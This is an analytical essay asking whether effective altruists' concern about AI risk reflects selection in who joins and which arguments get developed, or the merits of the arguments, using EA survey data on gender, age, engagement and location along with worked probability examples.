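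Alexander's description of the movement is more relevant to the question of membership. He said a founding belief of effective altruism was that people should at least consider trusting the maths when it gives a weird answer. For example, 80,000 Hours had estimated that an average doctor gives patients about 4 extra years of healthy life for each year of work. The same doctor could buy about 300 such years by donating a tenth of a $150,000 salary. Even if the first estimate were fifty times too low, the donation would still do more good. Similar reasoning had led members to pay for cheap medicines in Africa and to campaign for chickens. Alexander thought that anyone who made an honest effort to reason this way belonged in the "effective altruist tent", however far they took it. He gave less than a third of his own donations to work on existential risk.

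Leaders of the movement also called it a "big tent" in their reply to Matthews. They wrote that the people focused on AI were a minority whose arguments deserved to be heard, and that dismissing the suffering of people in poverty was indefensible. They added that effective altruists should follow their reasoning even when it led to unexpected conclusions.

If the movement is that open, people can join without worrying about AI, which limits selection on entry. But the same replies describe another kind of selection, since a movement that asks people to act on surprising calculations will tend to put off those who distrust them. The leaders were also describing an ideal, and *Doing EA Better* later argued that in practice employers and funders favoured people who already shared certain views.

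The day after his first reply, Alexander argued on Slate Star Codex that AI only seemed dominant because almost everyone outside the movement ignored it. Of the 813 people in the 2014 survey, 77 had donated to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. Only one of the conference's thirty or so events was explicitly about AI. A reader objected that "taking over" describes a trend, not a level. Alexander answered that the share of the movement concerned about AI was probably falling, since the movement had once consisted largely of LessWrong readers, but later surveys showed that he was wrong.

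### Selecting for good judgement

Selection and persuasion can also work together. Effective altruism might attract and keep people who are unusually good at evaluating arguments. In that case, membership would help explain the concern and also be a reason to take it seriously. Similarly, chess club members are a selected group, but White is probably winning if they all agree that it is.

*Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* makes a similar claim about the movement's leaders. Its author used to wonder whether the community had adopted ideas such as AI risk because they were accurate or because they were catchy. The author grew more impressed by the leaders' decisions after meeting more of them, especially since starting work at the research organisation Forethought. This testimony is first-hand, but people often think well of the reasoning of those who agree with them.

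The claim depends on whether members judge arguments well or just accept them easily. Two hypothetical groups consider an argument that has an even chance of being sound. Careful reasoners accept 80% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones, so their acceptance raises the chance that this one is sound to 80%. Receptive reasoners accept 90% of sound arguments and 80% of unsound ones, so their acceptance raises the chance only to about 53%. Both groups would probably accept a good argument about AI, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to see how often they reject bad arguments, particularly ones that are abstract, clever and appealing to them.

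Researchers could test whether members judge arguments better than similarly educated outsiders, using arguments whose quality is already known. For good judgement to explain the concern about AI, people who did well on this test would also have to be more worried about AI. Agreement about AI could not count as a sign of good judgement, because that would assume the conclusion. Ideally, researchers would test people before they joined, in case the movement teaches these skills instead of selecting for them.

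The closest existing evidence is about LessWrong readers, and it is mixed. Over a thousand of them answered reasoning questions in the site's 2012 survey. One question asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person if Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married. About 46% of the readers got it right, compared with 13% of students in an earlier Canadian study. But when the readers guessed the year the mathematician Thomas Bayes was born and rated their confidence, those who were about 50% sure were right only 17% of the time. A single trivia question is a poor test of calibration (whether people's confidence matches how often they are right), but overconfidence of that kind would matter a great deal in estimating the risk from AI.

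Matthews now trusts the community's judgement far more. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026), he calls it extremely obvious that he was wrong in 2015. He had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it, but only a small community seemed to care. Several people he met at the conference went on to do influential work on AI. They disagreed about its dangers, but all were open to the idea that it would improve quickly and could transform society.

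Matthews now works for a major funder of the movement, but his change of mind is still significant because the people he had dismissed foresaw something that most experts missed. However, they were right about how important AI would become, which doesn't establish that it will cause a catastrophe. Matthews also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation was often badly wrong. People who are open to strange ideas can make one correct bet whether or not they evaluate those ideas carefully, so a long record of forecasts is a better test of their judgement.

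## The view that selection weakens agreement but not the arguments

A middle position accepts that effective altruism selects for concern about AI, but holds that this weakens only the evidence from members' agreement. If people who find the case convincing join and people who don't stay away, it means little that so many thoughtful members agree. Their arguments may still be good, and the only way to find out is to check them. Similarly, nearly all members of a society for people who think Francis Bacon wrote Shakespeare's plays will say that he did, and their agreement is almost no evidence that they are right. But if they found a draft of *Hamlet* in Bacon's handwriting, it would be just as good evidence as if a sceptic had found it.

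A reader can check an argument by examining its premises. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, includes an argument with three premises: people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, they won't work out how to give those systems goals compatible with human welfare, and the systems will be competent enough to gain the power they need. If all three hold, AIs will end up controlling the future and will steer it away from what humans value. Each premise is true or false regardless of who believes it, and a reader can doubt the second without knowing anything about effective altruists. The list also includes counterarguments, and the first is that AIs might not tend to have bad goals at all.

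Judging the arguments separately from the people who accept them is hard, though, because selection can also affect which arguments a reader sees.

### Who spends years looking for arguments

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) complained that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments for AI risk, while no community had put the same effort into finding arguments against it. Sempere still estimated the chance of catastrophe at around 10%, and was criticizing people who put it at 70 or 80% within their lifetimes.

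Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side. Full-time researchers who believe in the danger find nine of theirs, while critics working in their spare time find three. Even if nobody lies and a reader weighs all twelve perfectly, the reader will see a balance of nine to three when the true balance is even.

A colleague in Samotsvety, Sempere's forecasting group, compared the situation to Christian apologetics. There are many more full-time apologists than full-time anti-apologists, so a fair-minded visitor will find the apologists better prepared. Libertarians and Marxists can probably also answer every common objection, while their opponents have never heard the answers. The colleague added that this doesn't make a view wrong, since defenders of evolution were right and had built up similar stocks of rebuttals to creationism.

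The imbalance may persist because doubters tend to leave rather than stay and argue. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and puts the risk at no more than one in a million is unlikely to spend years as a dissident in the field. A neuroscientist who doubts that larger neural networks will be enough, or an engineer who finds progress slow, goes back to other work. Their objections would probably sound weak if a believer questioned them as they left, but might sound much better after several years of full-time work. Sempere had also heard enthusiasts say that every newcomer rejects their theory for a different reason, and that they could win newcomers over by talking to each one individually. In those conversations, a lone doubter faces arguments that a whole community has prepared.

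### The reply from MIRI, and Sempere's rejoinder

Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, posted the longest reply in the comments. He wrote that every widespread claim is subject to some selection, but when a question has had advocates on both sides for decades, this usually means only that it takes "some more minutes" on Google to find all the key arguments. One would also expect to find many arguments for a claim if it were true.

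Bensinger also argued that a lopsided search matters less over time. Even if ten times as much effort went into finding reasons to worry than into finding reasons not to, that would distort the thousandth argument much less than the tenth. A simple model supports this up to a point. Suppose each year of full-time work uncovers a tenth of the good arguments still missing on one side. One year then finds 10% of them and ten years find 65%, which is a serious imbalance. But 30 years find 96% and 300 years find practically all of them, so the same tenfold difference in effort hardly matters.

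The model also exposes a weakness in the reply, which depends on how much work the critics have done in total. Bensinger conceded that their work had been shallower, more like what people do to win an argument at the water cooler or write a popular article. A search engine also can't find arguments that nobody has written down. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 experts in the field, started from the observation that many of the field's ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Critics outside those conversations can't rebut such ideas, and newcomers have nothing to check them against.

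Bensinger thought the most important selection effect worked against concern about AI risk. Machine learning researchers greatly outnumber people working on AI risk, and they stand to lose money and reputation if their work is seen as unsafe. But Bensinger also thought their incentives often led them to avoid the subject altogether. If so, their numbers add little to the case against concern, because researchers who say nothing contribute no arguments.

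Sempere replied to Bensinger that nobody was paid by a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" to say that MIRI was wrong. Bensinger, who had published a long list of reasons for worrying *less*, pointed to that list and to MIRI's history. MIRI originally aimed to build advanced AI as fast as possible, and by Bensinger's account an early major donor, Peter Thiel, withdrew after deciding that the organisation had become too gloomy. Another commenter objected that one list weighed little against everything else MIRI had written. Bensinger warned that if readers treat a pile of arguments for danger as propaganda, and a balanced list as proof that the writer isn't really worried, then nothing a worried person writes can count.

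MIRI's history is good evidence against the suspicion that it became worried for the money. It is much weaker evidence against Sempere, who answered that the complaint required neither dishonesty nor wishful thinking. The problem could lie with the group even if each person in it reasoned honestly, just as no conspiracy is needed to explain why medieval scholars produced so many proofs of God's existence.

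Sempere avoided the trap by weighing evidence according to its strength. Experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still change Sempere's mind, while weak or fuzzy arguments would count for much less. This rule is sensible because people who search long enough can find a plausible but loose argument for almost anything, including false claims, but they can't find a valid proof of a false claim. Knowing that the searchers were all on one side should therefore greatly reduce a reader's trust in a loose argument but hardly affect trust in a proof. Much of the classic case for AI risk relied on loose arguments, and Sempere was uneasy about long chains of reasoning built on imperfect concepts. Observations of real AI systems are less vulnerable to selection, provided that researchers also publish the tests in which nothing alarming happened.

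### Five plausible steps

Selection of people and selection of arguments reinforce each other when a case has several stages. Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes the economist Philip Trammell's description of this process. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and those who aren't impressed leave. The rest raise objections and hear a second round, after which some of them leave too. After a few rounds, most people who know the arguments in depth believe them. This can happen even if most of a randomly chosen audience would remain unconvinced after hearing every round.

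Suppose, using invented numbers, that the case has five steps, any listener has an 80% chance of accepting each one, and anyone who rejects a step leaves. Of 1,000 people, 800 accept the first step, 640 the second, 512 the third, 410 the fourth and 328 the fifth. Among the 410 who heard the last step, 80% believe the whole case, compared with 33% of the original audience.

Two thirds of the audience left because they objected to one of the five steps. The case needs all five, so it fails if any of those objections is right. The believers still have a further reason to feel secure, because four out of five people who heard each step found nothing wrong with it. A believer can therefore truthfully tell any doubter that most informed people reject the doubter's objection.

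In an exchange that Noosphere89 reproduces, the writer 1a3orn suggested that the process may even favour groups that open with a bad argument. Advance-fee scams work similarly, since an absurd story about a foreign fortune quickly puts off people who would have asked awkward questions later. A belief system could benefit from the same filter without anyone in it intending to deceive.

A weakness of the model is that people who leave may simply be wrong. Raemon, a LessWrong commenter, had been wary of the case for AI risk because it was complicated and a clever speaker might make it sound true. Over about four years, Raemon read critics' replies, including those of the economist Robin Hanson, and came to think that many of them hadn't understood the main points, which increased Raemon's confidence in the case. Noosphere89 agreed that bad rebuttals are some evidence for a claim but thought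 selection still tightly limited how much anyone could learn from them. The filter would also produce bad rebuttals, because people who leave at an early step never hear the later ones.

### When a field agrees on its questions

Selection could also affect what people think needs explaining. According to an essay on the EA Forum, AI safety researchers within effective altruism share a worldview in which machines as capable as humans will probably arrive soon and everything else matters mainly in relation to them. People who feel that urgency have the strongest motive to enter the field. In time they become senior, set research agendas and award grants to work that fits their outlook. Newcomers then adopt the outlook, and the cycle repeats.

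According to the essayist, this affects conversations before anyone offers an argument. Researchers often ask each other "what's your threat model?", meaning how they expect AI to cause a catastrophe. The answers vary, but an outsider may reject the question because it assumes that a catastrophe is the thing to explain. Insiders are then tempted to conclude that the outsider hasn't studied the subject, reasons badly or is in denial.

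The essay was a rough draft, and the essayist describes its evidence as impressions from several years of talking to people in the field. The essay also combines selection in who joins the field with persuasion after they join, and persuasion alone could produce uniform views.

A reader objected that the people who attended a large AI safety conference in February were cautious about uncertainty and also worried about war, inequality and climate change. The essayist agreed to limit the claim to effective altruists. Another reader said that even effective altruists are divided between those who expect superintelligent machines to kill everyone and those who expect serious disruption that somebody needs to manage. The essayist replied that people often move between such positions as evidence comes in, but that few abandon the wider outlook. Researchers could test this by following people who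 enter the field and recording why some of them leave. Interviews with current experts, like those in *Big Picture AI Safety*, can reveal disagreements among people who stayed, but they leave out anyone who rejected the whole approach and left for other work.

If the essayist is right, a reader who follows the advice to judge the field's arguments on their merits also needs to ask what someone with a different starting point would have studied. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, might spend years studying how institutions adapt to new technology, and might find reassuring evidence that nobody looking for routes to disaster would have collected.

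### How much the share of believers can reveal

The effect of selection on agreement can be calculated exactly in a simple example. Suppose the case for AI risk convinces 10% of the people who hear it if it is sound, and 5% if it is not. Suppose also that 20% of the people it convinces join the community, compared with 1% of everyone else.

| Out of 1,000 people who hear the case | Sound, joining ratio 20 | Unsound, joining ratio 20 | Unsound, joining ratio 42 |
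|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Unconvinced | 900 | 950 | 950 |
| Convinced people who join | 20 | 10 | 21 |
| Unconvinced people who join | 9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Share of the community that is convinced | 20 / 29 = 69% | 10 / 19.5 = 51% | 21 / 30.5 = 69% |

If convinced people are 20 times as likely to join as unconvinced people, the community ends up 69% convinced when the case is sound and 51% convinced when it is not. Either way, most members are convinced, although at least nine in ten of the people who heard the case were not. In the last column the ratio is 42, and the community ends up 69% convinced even though the case is unsound.

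The general rule is easiest to state in odds, meaning the number of convinced people divided by the number of unconvinced:

odds inside the community = joining ratio × odds among everyone who heard the case

For the sound case this gives odds of 20 × (10/90) ≈ 2.2, or 69%. For the unsound case with the higher ratio it gives 42 × (5/95) ≈ 2.2, also 69%. By the same rule, a community that is 69% convinced could come from an audience in which 31% found the case convincing if the joining ratio was 5, or only about 2% if it was 100.

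So the share of believers can be decisive or worthless as evidence, depending on what else is known. An outsider who knows that the ratio is 20 can infer from a figure of 69% that the case is sound, provided the community is large enough to rule out chance. But an outsider who thinks 20 and 42 are equally likely, and starts at even odds on whether the case is sound, learns nothing from 69%, because a sound case with moderate selection and an unsound case with stronger selection remain equally likely explanations.

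The size of the community doesn't help show whether the case is sound either. In the table, 29 people join if the case is sound and the ratio is 20, and about 30 join if it is unsound and the ratio is 42. Nobody knows how many people have heard the case and not joined, so the fraction of hearers who joined is also unknown.

The same rule applies to people who leave. If people who are convinced are five times as likely to join as those who aren't, and then four times as likely to stay, the combined ratio is again 20. Moderate differences at each stage can therefore turn a minority view in the audience into the majority view in the community. If members first hear the case after joining for some other reason, the ratio depends only on who stays.

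### An audience that nobody selected

Asking the original audience directly avoids the problem, because it requires no information about who joined or why. Of 500 randomly chosen people who heard the case, about 50 would find it convincing if it were sound and about 25 if it were not. Chance would typically move those numbers by five to seven either way, so a result near 50 would be strong evidence that the case was sound.

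AI Impacts ran a similar test. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports four polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, then read one argument and estimated again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

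The control undercuts this apparent slight support for the arguments. Some participants read a text that the pollsters introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but which argued only that AI could contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from the bottom of the eleven texts at raising people's estimates, but third from the top when participants rated how compelling the texts were. A commenter suggested that some participants may have meant that it was a good argument about music. Either way, the ratings did not separate relevant arguments from an irrelevant one.

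Presentation also mattered. In a small first round that paired each argument with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. The pollsters think the counterarguments caused most of the difference between this round and later ones. The least persuasive text was an appeal to expert opinion. A commenter noticed that it suggested a risk of around 5%, while participants' average estimate before reading anything was 24%, so it may have lowered their estimates simply by giving them a smaller number.

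The polls were informal and tested one short text, not the full case. But they draw attention to the assumption in the calculation above that a sound case convinces twice as many people as an unsound one. If the true figures were 10% and 9%, a random audience's reactions would be free of selection effects but would reveal very little about whether the case was sound. Noosphere89 raises a similar difficulty about fields such as theoretical physics, where a few exceptional people make much of the progress. Most of the public would reject a correct new theory about as often as an incorrect one. In such a field, a small group with strange beliefs might be the only people who understand the evidence, or might be the product of selection, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

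### What independent judges would add

The ideal evidence would come from people who were chosen at random from those able to judge the case and who studied it separately. Suppose 100 such people each have a 60% chance of accepting a sound case and a 40% chance of accepting an unsound one. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that the case is sound by 1.5 (60 divided by 40), and each rejection divides them by 1.5. If 60 people accept and 40 reject, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 to the power of 20, so someone who started at even odds should now think the case is about 3,300 times as likely to be sound as unsound.

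This panel is less united than the 69% community in the table, but its verdict is far more informative because nobody chose the judges for their opinions and no judge copied another. If the 100 judges had divided into five groups of twenty, each repeating its leader's opinion, 60 acceptances would represent three opinions against two. The odds would be only 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

Most real communities fall somewhere between copying and complete independence. When *n* people make estimates whose errors have a correlation of *r* with one another, averaging them removes as much error as averaging this many independent estimates:

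n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a modest correlation of 0.1, a hundred people provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones. A thousand provide about as much as ten, and adding more people never raises the number above ten. The agreement of thousands of like-minded members of a movement may therefore provide little more evidence than the agreement of a small committee, even if selection on entry had no effect.

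People who read the same authors can come to share the same errors, but Sempere was more worried about social pressure. People who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area tended to become more concerned about AI. Sempere had also attended a rationality camp where organisers took young people out of their ordinary lives for long periods, which made them more receptive to strange ideas, whether true or false. The camp later tried to correct this. Bensinger answered that the social pressure outside the community to laugh at AI risk was stronger, and that a supportive group could help people think seriously about something that sounds like science fiction. Both may be right, in which case counting heads overstates how many people, inside or outside the community, formed their opinions independently.

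Deference causes a less obvious kind of double counting. A commenter who had worked at 80,000 Hours described partly deferring to people who knew a lot about AI and gave high estimates, then discounting the result because of worries like Sempere's, and ending up near 5%. This is a reasonable way to form a private opinion, but suppose ten people who would each have said 1% move to 5% after hearing a well-known researcher say 50%. An outsider who surveys the group will find eleven people who put the risk at 5% or more, though only one reached such a figure by examining the case. The commenter also saw that this habit could reward exaggeration, because researchers who expect their estimates to be discounted have a reason to give higher ones.

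Sempere recommended distinguishing the probability that a particular argument supports from the probability a person accepts after considering everything, including the chance that the argument is mistaken. A similar separation would help with deference. If members recorded what they thought before hearing anyone else's estimate, outsiders could count each judgement once and see how much the members had agreed before sharing their views.

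## Whether gender, age, profession and place predict concern among members

If being a man or a programmer makes people worry about AI, members with those traits should rate AI risk higher than members without them. The EA Survey's analysts have looked for such differences in most rounds, usually with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how ratings vary with one trait when the other traits in the model stay the same. They can then check, for example, whether men rate AI risk higher than women of the same age who are equally involved in the movement.

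| Survey | People who rated causes | Traits in the main models | Traits that went with support for AI or longtermist causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,455 | gender, age, diet, membership of groups, how people got involved | being a man, being younger, belonging to LessWrong or the EA Forum |
| 2019 | 2,033 | much the same, plus engagement | belonging to LessWrong, joining through 80,000 Hours |
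| 2022 | about 3,000 | gender, age, ethnicity, student status, year of joining, engagement, living in the US | high engagement (strongest), being a man, younger or white |
| 2024 | about 1,850 | the same, without living in the US | high engagement (strongest), being a man (marginally) |

### The gap between men and women

In 2018, 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women called AI risk the top priority, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*. Women were more likely than men to choose climate change (15.7% against 7.9%). Women were still less likely to choose AI in a regression that controlled for age, diet and group membership. McCormick's *EA Survey 2017 Series* (2017) reports that 10.9% of male donors and 1.6% of female donors gave to organisations focused on the far future, although the survey listed only two such organisations.

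Later surveys found less evidence that gender predicts concern. In 2019, men again gave AI risk a higher average rating than women, and the difference was statistically significant. But Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* also reported the strongest associations from its regressions, and gender was not among those for AI risk. It was among those for climate change, where men had roughly half the odds of giving a higher rating. Once the model accounted for other traits, the gender difference on AI risk was therefore probably smaller than the one on climate change, or too uncertain to report.

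For 2020, Rethink Priorities used a simpler model containing only gender and engagement. Among the more engaged respondents, men and everyone else supported longtermist causes about equally. But women and non-binary people rated neartermist causes higher than men did at every level of engagement.

For the 2022 result, the analysts subtracted each person's average rating of the neartermist causes from their average rating of the longtermist ones. Men scored higher on this difference, but they could have done so without being more worried about AI. Suppose men and women agree about AI and both give the longtermist causes an average of 3.8, while men give the neartermist causes 3.2 and women give them 3.6. Men then score 0.6 and women 0.2. *EA Survey*, the report on the 2022 ratings, says that men did give lower priority to both poverty and mental health.

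In 2024, being a man was only marginally associated with giving a larger share of the movement's resources to longtermist causes. Gender differences were clearer on climate change and mental health, which women and non-binary respondents rated higher. The gap on AI may have narrowed since 2018, but the surveys can't show this because the analysts changed both their models and the questions they were trying to answer. The best-supported conclusion is that men in the movement have prioritised AI more than women have, and that some of the difference in their priorities comes from how they rate other causes.

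### Groups and engagement

Membership of particular groups predicted concern more strongly than gender did. In 2019, LessWrong members had 2.5 times the odds of calling AI risk the top priority that similar non-members had (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.4). If a non-member had a 20% chance of doing so, a similar LessWrong member would have about a 38% chance (31% to 46% across the confidence interval). People who had got involved through 80,000 Hours had odds 1.9 times as high as those who hadn't.

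The 2019 survey also required respondents to choose one broad area: global poverty, animal welfare, building the movement, the long-term future or "other". LessWrong members were 20 percentage points more likely than similar non-members to choose the long-term future. For people who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours, the difference was 15 points.

By 2022, the models no longer included LessWrong membership, and engagement had the largest associations. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes and 13% only to neartermist ones. Among the rest, the figures were 26% and 31%. Engagement was also the strongest predictor in 2024, when highly engaged respondents gave higher ratings to AI risk itself. These differences don't show whether engagement or concern came first, since people worried about AI may become more involved.

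A reader of the 2022 report suspected that the engagement scale created part of the difference, because it gives little credit for a career in global health outside the movement. David Moss, one of the analysts, agreed that engagement was not the same as commitment. But he said other measures gave similar results. Giving What We Can began with a focus on global poverty, yet even people who had taken its pledge, he said, leaned more towards longtermist causes than other respondents did.

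Controlling for group membership and engagement in a regression can also hide part of the effect of gender. Dullaghan's *EA Survey 2018 Series* notes that women were less well represented in the movement's online groups. Suppose 50% of LessWrong members and 20% of non-members are worried about AI, whatever their gender, and that 30% of men and 10% of women are members. Then 29% of men and 23% of women are worried. A regression that includes LessWrong membership would put the effect of gender at zero, because men and women with the same membership status are equally worried. That correctly describes the effect of gender among people in the same groups, but a critic who says that the movement is worried because it is full of men may care about the whole six-point gap.

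### How much the models explain

All these models leave most of the disagreement between members unexplained. In 2018 none explained more than 17% of the variation in people's priorities. In 2019 the models of individual causes explained between 2% and 11%, and the model of the single broad choice explained about 15%. When a model explains 10% of the variation, its prediction errors are typically only about 5% smaller than the errors from guessing the average for everyone.

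However, a trait can explain very little variation and still make a large difference to the average. In 2018, men were more than twice as likely as women to put AI first, yet gender alone would explain only about 2.6% of the variation in who did so. This is because 77% of men and 91% of women did not put AI first, so the best guess about any one person is "no" regardless of gender. The low figures show only that nobody can reliably pick out the worried members from a list of their traits.

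Rethink Charity also cautioned that many of the traits overlap, which makes their effects hard to separate. The analysts also assumed in their model that a trait has the same effect at every point on the five-point scale, so that whatever moves someone from 4 to 5 also moves someone from 1 to 2. They thought this was unlikely, and that their estimates were probably too high.

A better model might have found patterns that these missed, such as age mattering only among men or only in certain countries. The survey team checked for this in 2024 with a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees and can pick up such combinations. They gave it all the demographic information in the dataset, including every category of answer rather than just "white" or "not white". When they tested it on people whose answers it had not used, it did little or no better than the simple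 regression. This is good evidence that the survey's demographic information contains no strong hidden pattern, though the test could not cover traits that the survey did not measure.

### Age and ethnicity

Younger members lean more towards AI and longtermist causes. In 2018 they were more likely than older members to put AI first. In 2022 older respondents rated longtermist causes lower and neartermist causes higher than younger respondents did, so the gap between the two was substantially smaller for them. By 2024, however, age was not substantially related to how respondents divided the movement's resources.

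The early age result fits poorly with an explanation based on the passage of time. The movement's median age rose from 28 to 31 between 2018 and 2024, and ratings of AI risk also rose. If members become less interested in AI as they age, something else must have more than offset that decline.

Of the demographic traits in the familiar caricature, being white has the least support as a cause of concern about AI. Ethnicity added little to the 2018 models. In 2022, white respondents preferred longtermist over neartermist causes slightly more strongly than other respondents did, partly because they rated the neartermist causes slightly lower. In 2024, ethnicity had no substantial relationship with the division of resources.

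### Subjects and jobs

Dylan Matthews's original complaint was about computer science majors, so a comparison by subject or occupation would be the most direct test. The survey reports don't appear to compare the average rating of AI risk among programmers or computer science graduates with the average for everyone else.

*Analysis Details*, a technical note on the 2018 regressions, reports that the analysts tried adding academic subject and career type to their models. Career type did not improve the models, but its categories were earning to give, non-profit work, research and "other", so a software engineer who donates her salary would have been in the same category as a banker who does the same. "Certain academic disciplines" did add explanatory power, but the note's text doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether they include computer science or only other subjects, such as philosophy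 or economics. Education level, income and the amount people donated added little.

The 2019 survey also asked people what they had studied, but the analysts left the answers out of the regressions because they worried about cherry-picking. That worry is reasonable, because a dozen subjects and a dozen causes give 144 possible associations, and about seven would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance alone. An analyst could then report the one that fits a popular story. The analysts could have avoided this problem by choosing a single comparison in advance, such as concern about AI risk among people who studied computer science and among those who studied anything else.

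A separate analysis of 1,307 people looked for clusters of traits and priorities, using variables that included field of study, gender, education and politics. The variables that mattered most measured participation in the community, and people who were very active tended to rank AI risk highly. This suggests that field of study was not the main dividing line among members, but the analysis does not give the size of any difference between computer scientists and others. The only trait related to work or study in the 2022 and 2024 regressions is whether someone is a student. Being a student had minor effects in 2022, and in 2024 students gave marginally less to near-term human causes.

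So the claim about computer scientists remains largely untested among members. The survey neither supports nor refutes it, because the survey's weak demographic results are mostly about gender, age and ethnicity.

### The Bay Area and other places

Living in the San Francisco Bay Area was associated with concern about AI. In 2017, 62.7% of respondents there rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6% elsewhere. Only about 55 to 70 respondents lived in the area, so chance would typically move their figure by six or seven points, but it is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, Bay Area members rated AI risk and global poverty highest, while members in New York, Boston and Sydney rated global poverty and climate change highest. In 2020, Rethink Priorities found that Bay Area members rated AI risk higher than did members in Chicago or the large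 group living outside the main hubs.

These comparisons don't account for other differences between the cities. In 2020, Bay Area members were also more engaged than members outside the hubs, and more engaged members tend to be more concerned about AI. McCormick points out that many of the movement's organisations are in the area. Someone already worried about AI might move there for a job, so the local culture may not have caused the concern.

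The area is also too small to account for much of the movement's concern. In 2017 its residents made up 3.7% of survey respondents and 9.6% of those who called AI the top priority, so they were about 2.6 times as likely as the average respondent to put AI first. But removing them from the survey would have lowered the share who put AI first only from about 16% to 15%. This calculation leaves out any influence they had on members elsewhere.

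Differences between countries are smaller and less consistent. In 2018, 21.6% of German respondents, 20.3% of Americans and 14.0% of Britons called AI risk the top priority, compared with 19.3% of all respondents. But in both 2022 and 2024, British respondents leaned more towards longtermist causes than Americans did. *EA Survey 2024* puts the difference at about 0.18 points, while individuals typically differed from their own country's average by about one point. A randomly chosen British member would therefore lean further towards longtermist causes than a randomly chosen American only about 55% of the time. The 2018 figures cover AI alone and the later ones cover a broader set of causes, so British respondents' views on AI may have changed less than the comparison suggests.

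In the 2022 regressions, living in the United States was associated with slightly lower ratings for longtermist causes. The 2024 regressions initially showed a difference in AI risk ratings between members inside and outside the country, but this was probably because a few countries with unusual ratings, such as the Philippines and India, shifted the average for everyone outside the United States. When the survey team looked at each country separately, the United States was much like most others, so the team dropped the comparison. The small difference in 2022 may have had the same cause.

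One regional pattern does fit the idea that comfortable people find it easier to worry about the distant future. In 2020, members outside Europe and the United States gave AI risk lower ratings and global poverty higher ones. They were also the most likely to say they had worried about money or unstable employment in childhood. But these are regional averages, so the members who had worried about money may not be the ones who gave AI low ratings. Members outside Europe and the United States were also less engaged.

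### What an even split of men and women would change

A gap between groups affects the movement's average only as far as the movement has an unusual mix of those groups. For gender, the calculation is:

change in average = change in men's share × (men's average − everyone else's average)

Men made up 68.8% of respondents in 2024, so an even split would lower their share by 18.8 percentage points. If men rated AI risk half a point higher than everyone else on the five-point scale, this shift would lower the average rating by 0.188 × 0.5 = 0.094 points. A full-point gap would lower it by 0.188. The average respondent in 2024 rated AI risk just below a near-top priority, and either change would leave it close to that level. But AI risk was tied with global health and poverty for the highest rating, so a drop of 0.1 could be enough to put global health and poverty ahead.

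The half-point gap is an assumption, but the calculation can also be done with real percentages from 2018. That year, 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women put AI first, so an even split between men and women would have lowered the overall figure from about 18% to 16%. A more generous estimate for 2024 assumes that men were still 2.4 times as likely as everyone else to put AI first. Since 35% did so overall, that would mean about 43% of men and 18% of everyone else, and an even split would give 30%. On this estimate, the surplus of men would account for about a seventh of the support for AI as the top priority. The true fraction is probably smaller, since later surveys found weaker gender differences.

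Reweighting for engagement makes a larger difference. In 2022, 38% of respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes. If highly engaged people made up 23% of the group, as in the earlier illustration, instead of 55%, that figure would fall to 31%. The share who favoured only neartermist causes would rise from 21% to 27%.

Age is harder to correct for. Most adults in rich countries are over 35, but in 2020 only about a fifth of respondents were. Weighting the sample to match the general population would make each older respondent count as several people, so the result would depend heavily on a few hundred unusual people.

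That difficulty points to a problem with all these calculations, which assume that the women or older people who would have to join to balance the membership would have the same views as the women or older people who already belong. If current members are unusual for their gender or age, their views are a poor guide to what a more typical membership would think.

### Why weak correlations leave room for strong selection

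Selection can be very strong even when no demographic trait predicts concern among members. The simplest case is selection on the opinion itself, as in the earlier example, where 69% of members were convinced because convinced people were 20 times as likely to join. If men and women are equally likely to be convinced by the case for AI risk, and the same ratio applies to both, 69% of the men and 69% of the women who join will be convinced. Gender would not predict concern among members, although nearly all the difference between members and outsiders would come from who joined.

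Selection on a trait can also hide that trait's importance, because it is hard to measure the effect of a characteristic in a survey of members when nearly all of them share it. Statisticians call this restricted range. Suppose people's enjoyment of abstract argument is spread evenly across a scale from 0 to 10. Each point raises a person's rating of AI risk by 0.2 on average, and other influences typically move the rating up or down by about one point. In the whole population, the enjoyment scores would explain 25% of the variation in ratings.

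Now suppose that only people with scores from 8 to 10 join. A taste for abstract argument would make the average member rate AI risk 0.8 points higher than the average person, but the scores would explain just over 1% of the variation among members. An analyst might wrongly conclude from that 1% that the trait hardly matters. In principle, the analyst could avoid this mistake by estimating how much each point adds to the rating, which would still be 0.2 among members. But that would require a good measure of the trait and enough members to detect a small difference.

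Education may have added little to the 2018 models because most members are highly educated, so education varies little among them. Lack of variation is a poor explanation for the weak gender effects, since about three in ten respondents are not men, which is enough to detect a large difference in a survey of this size.

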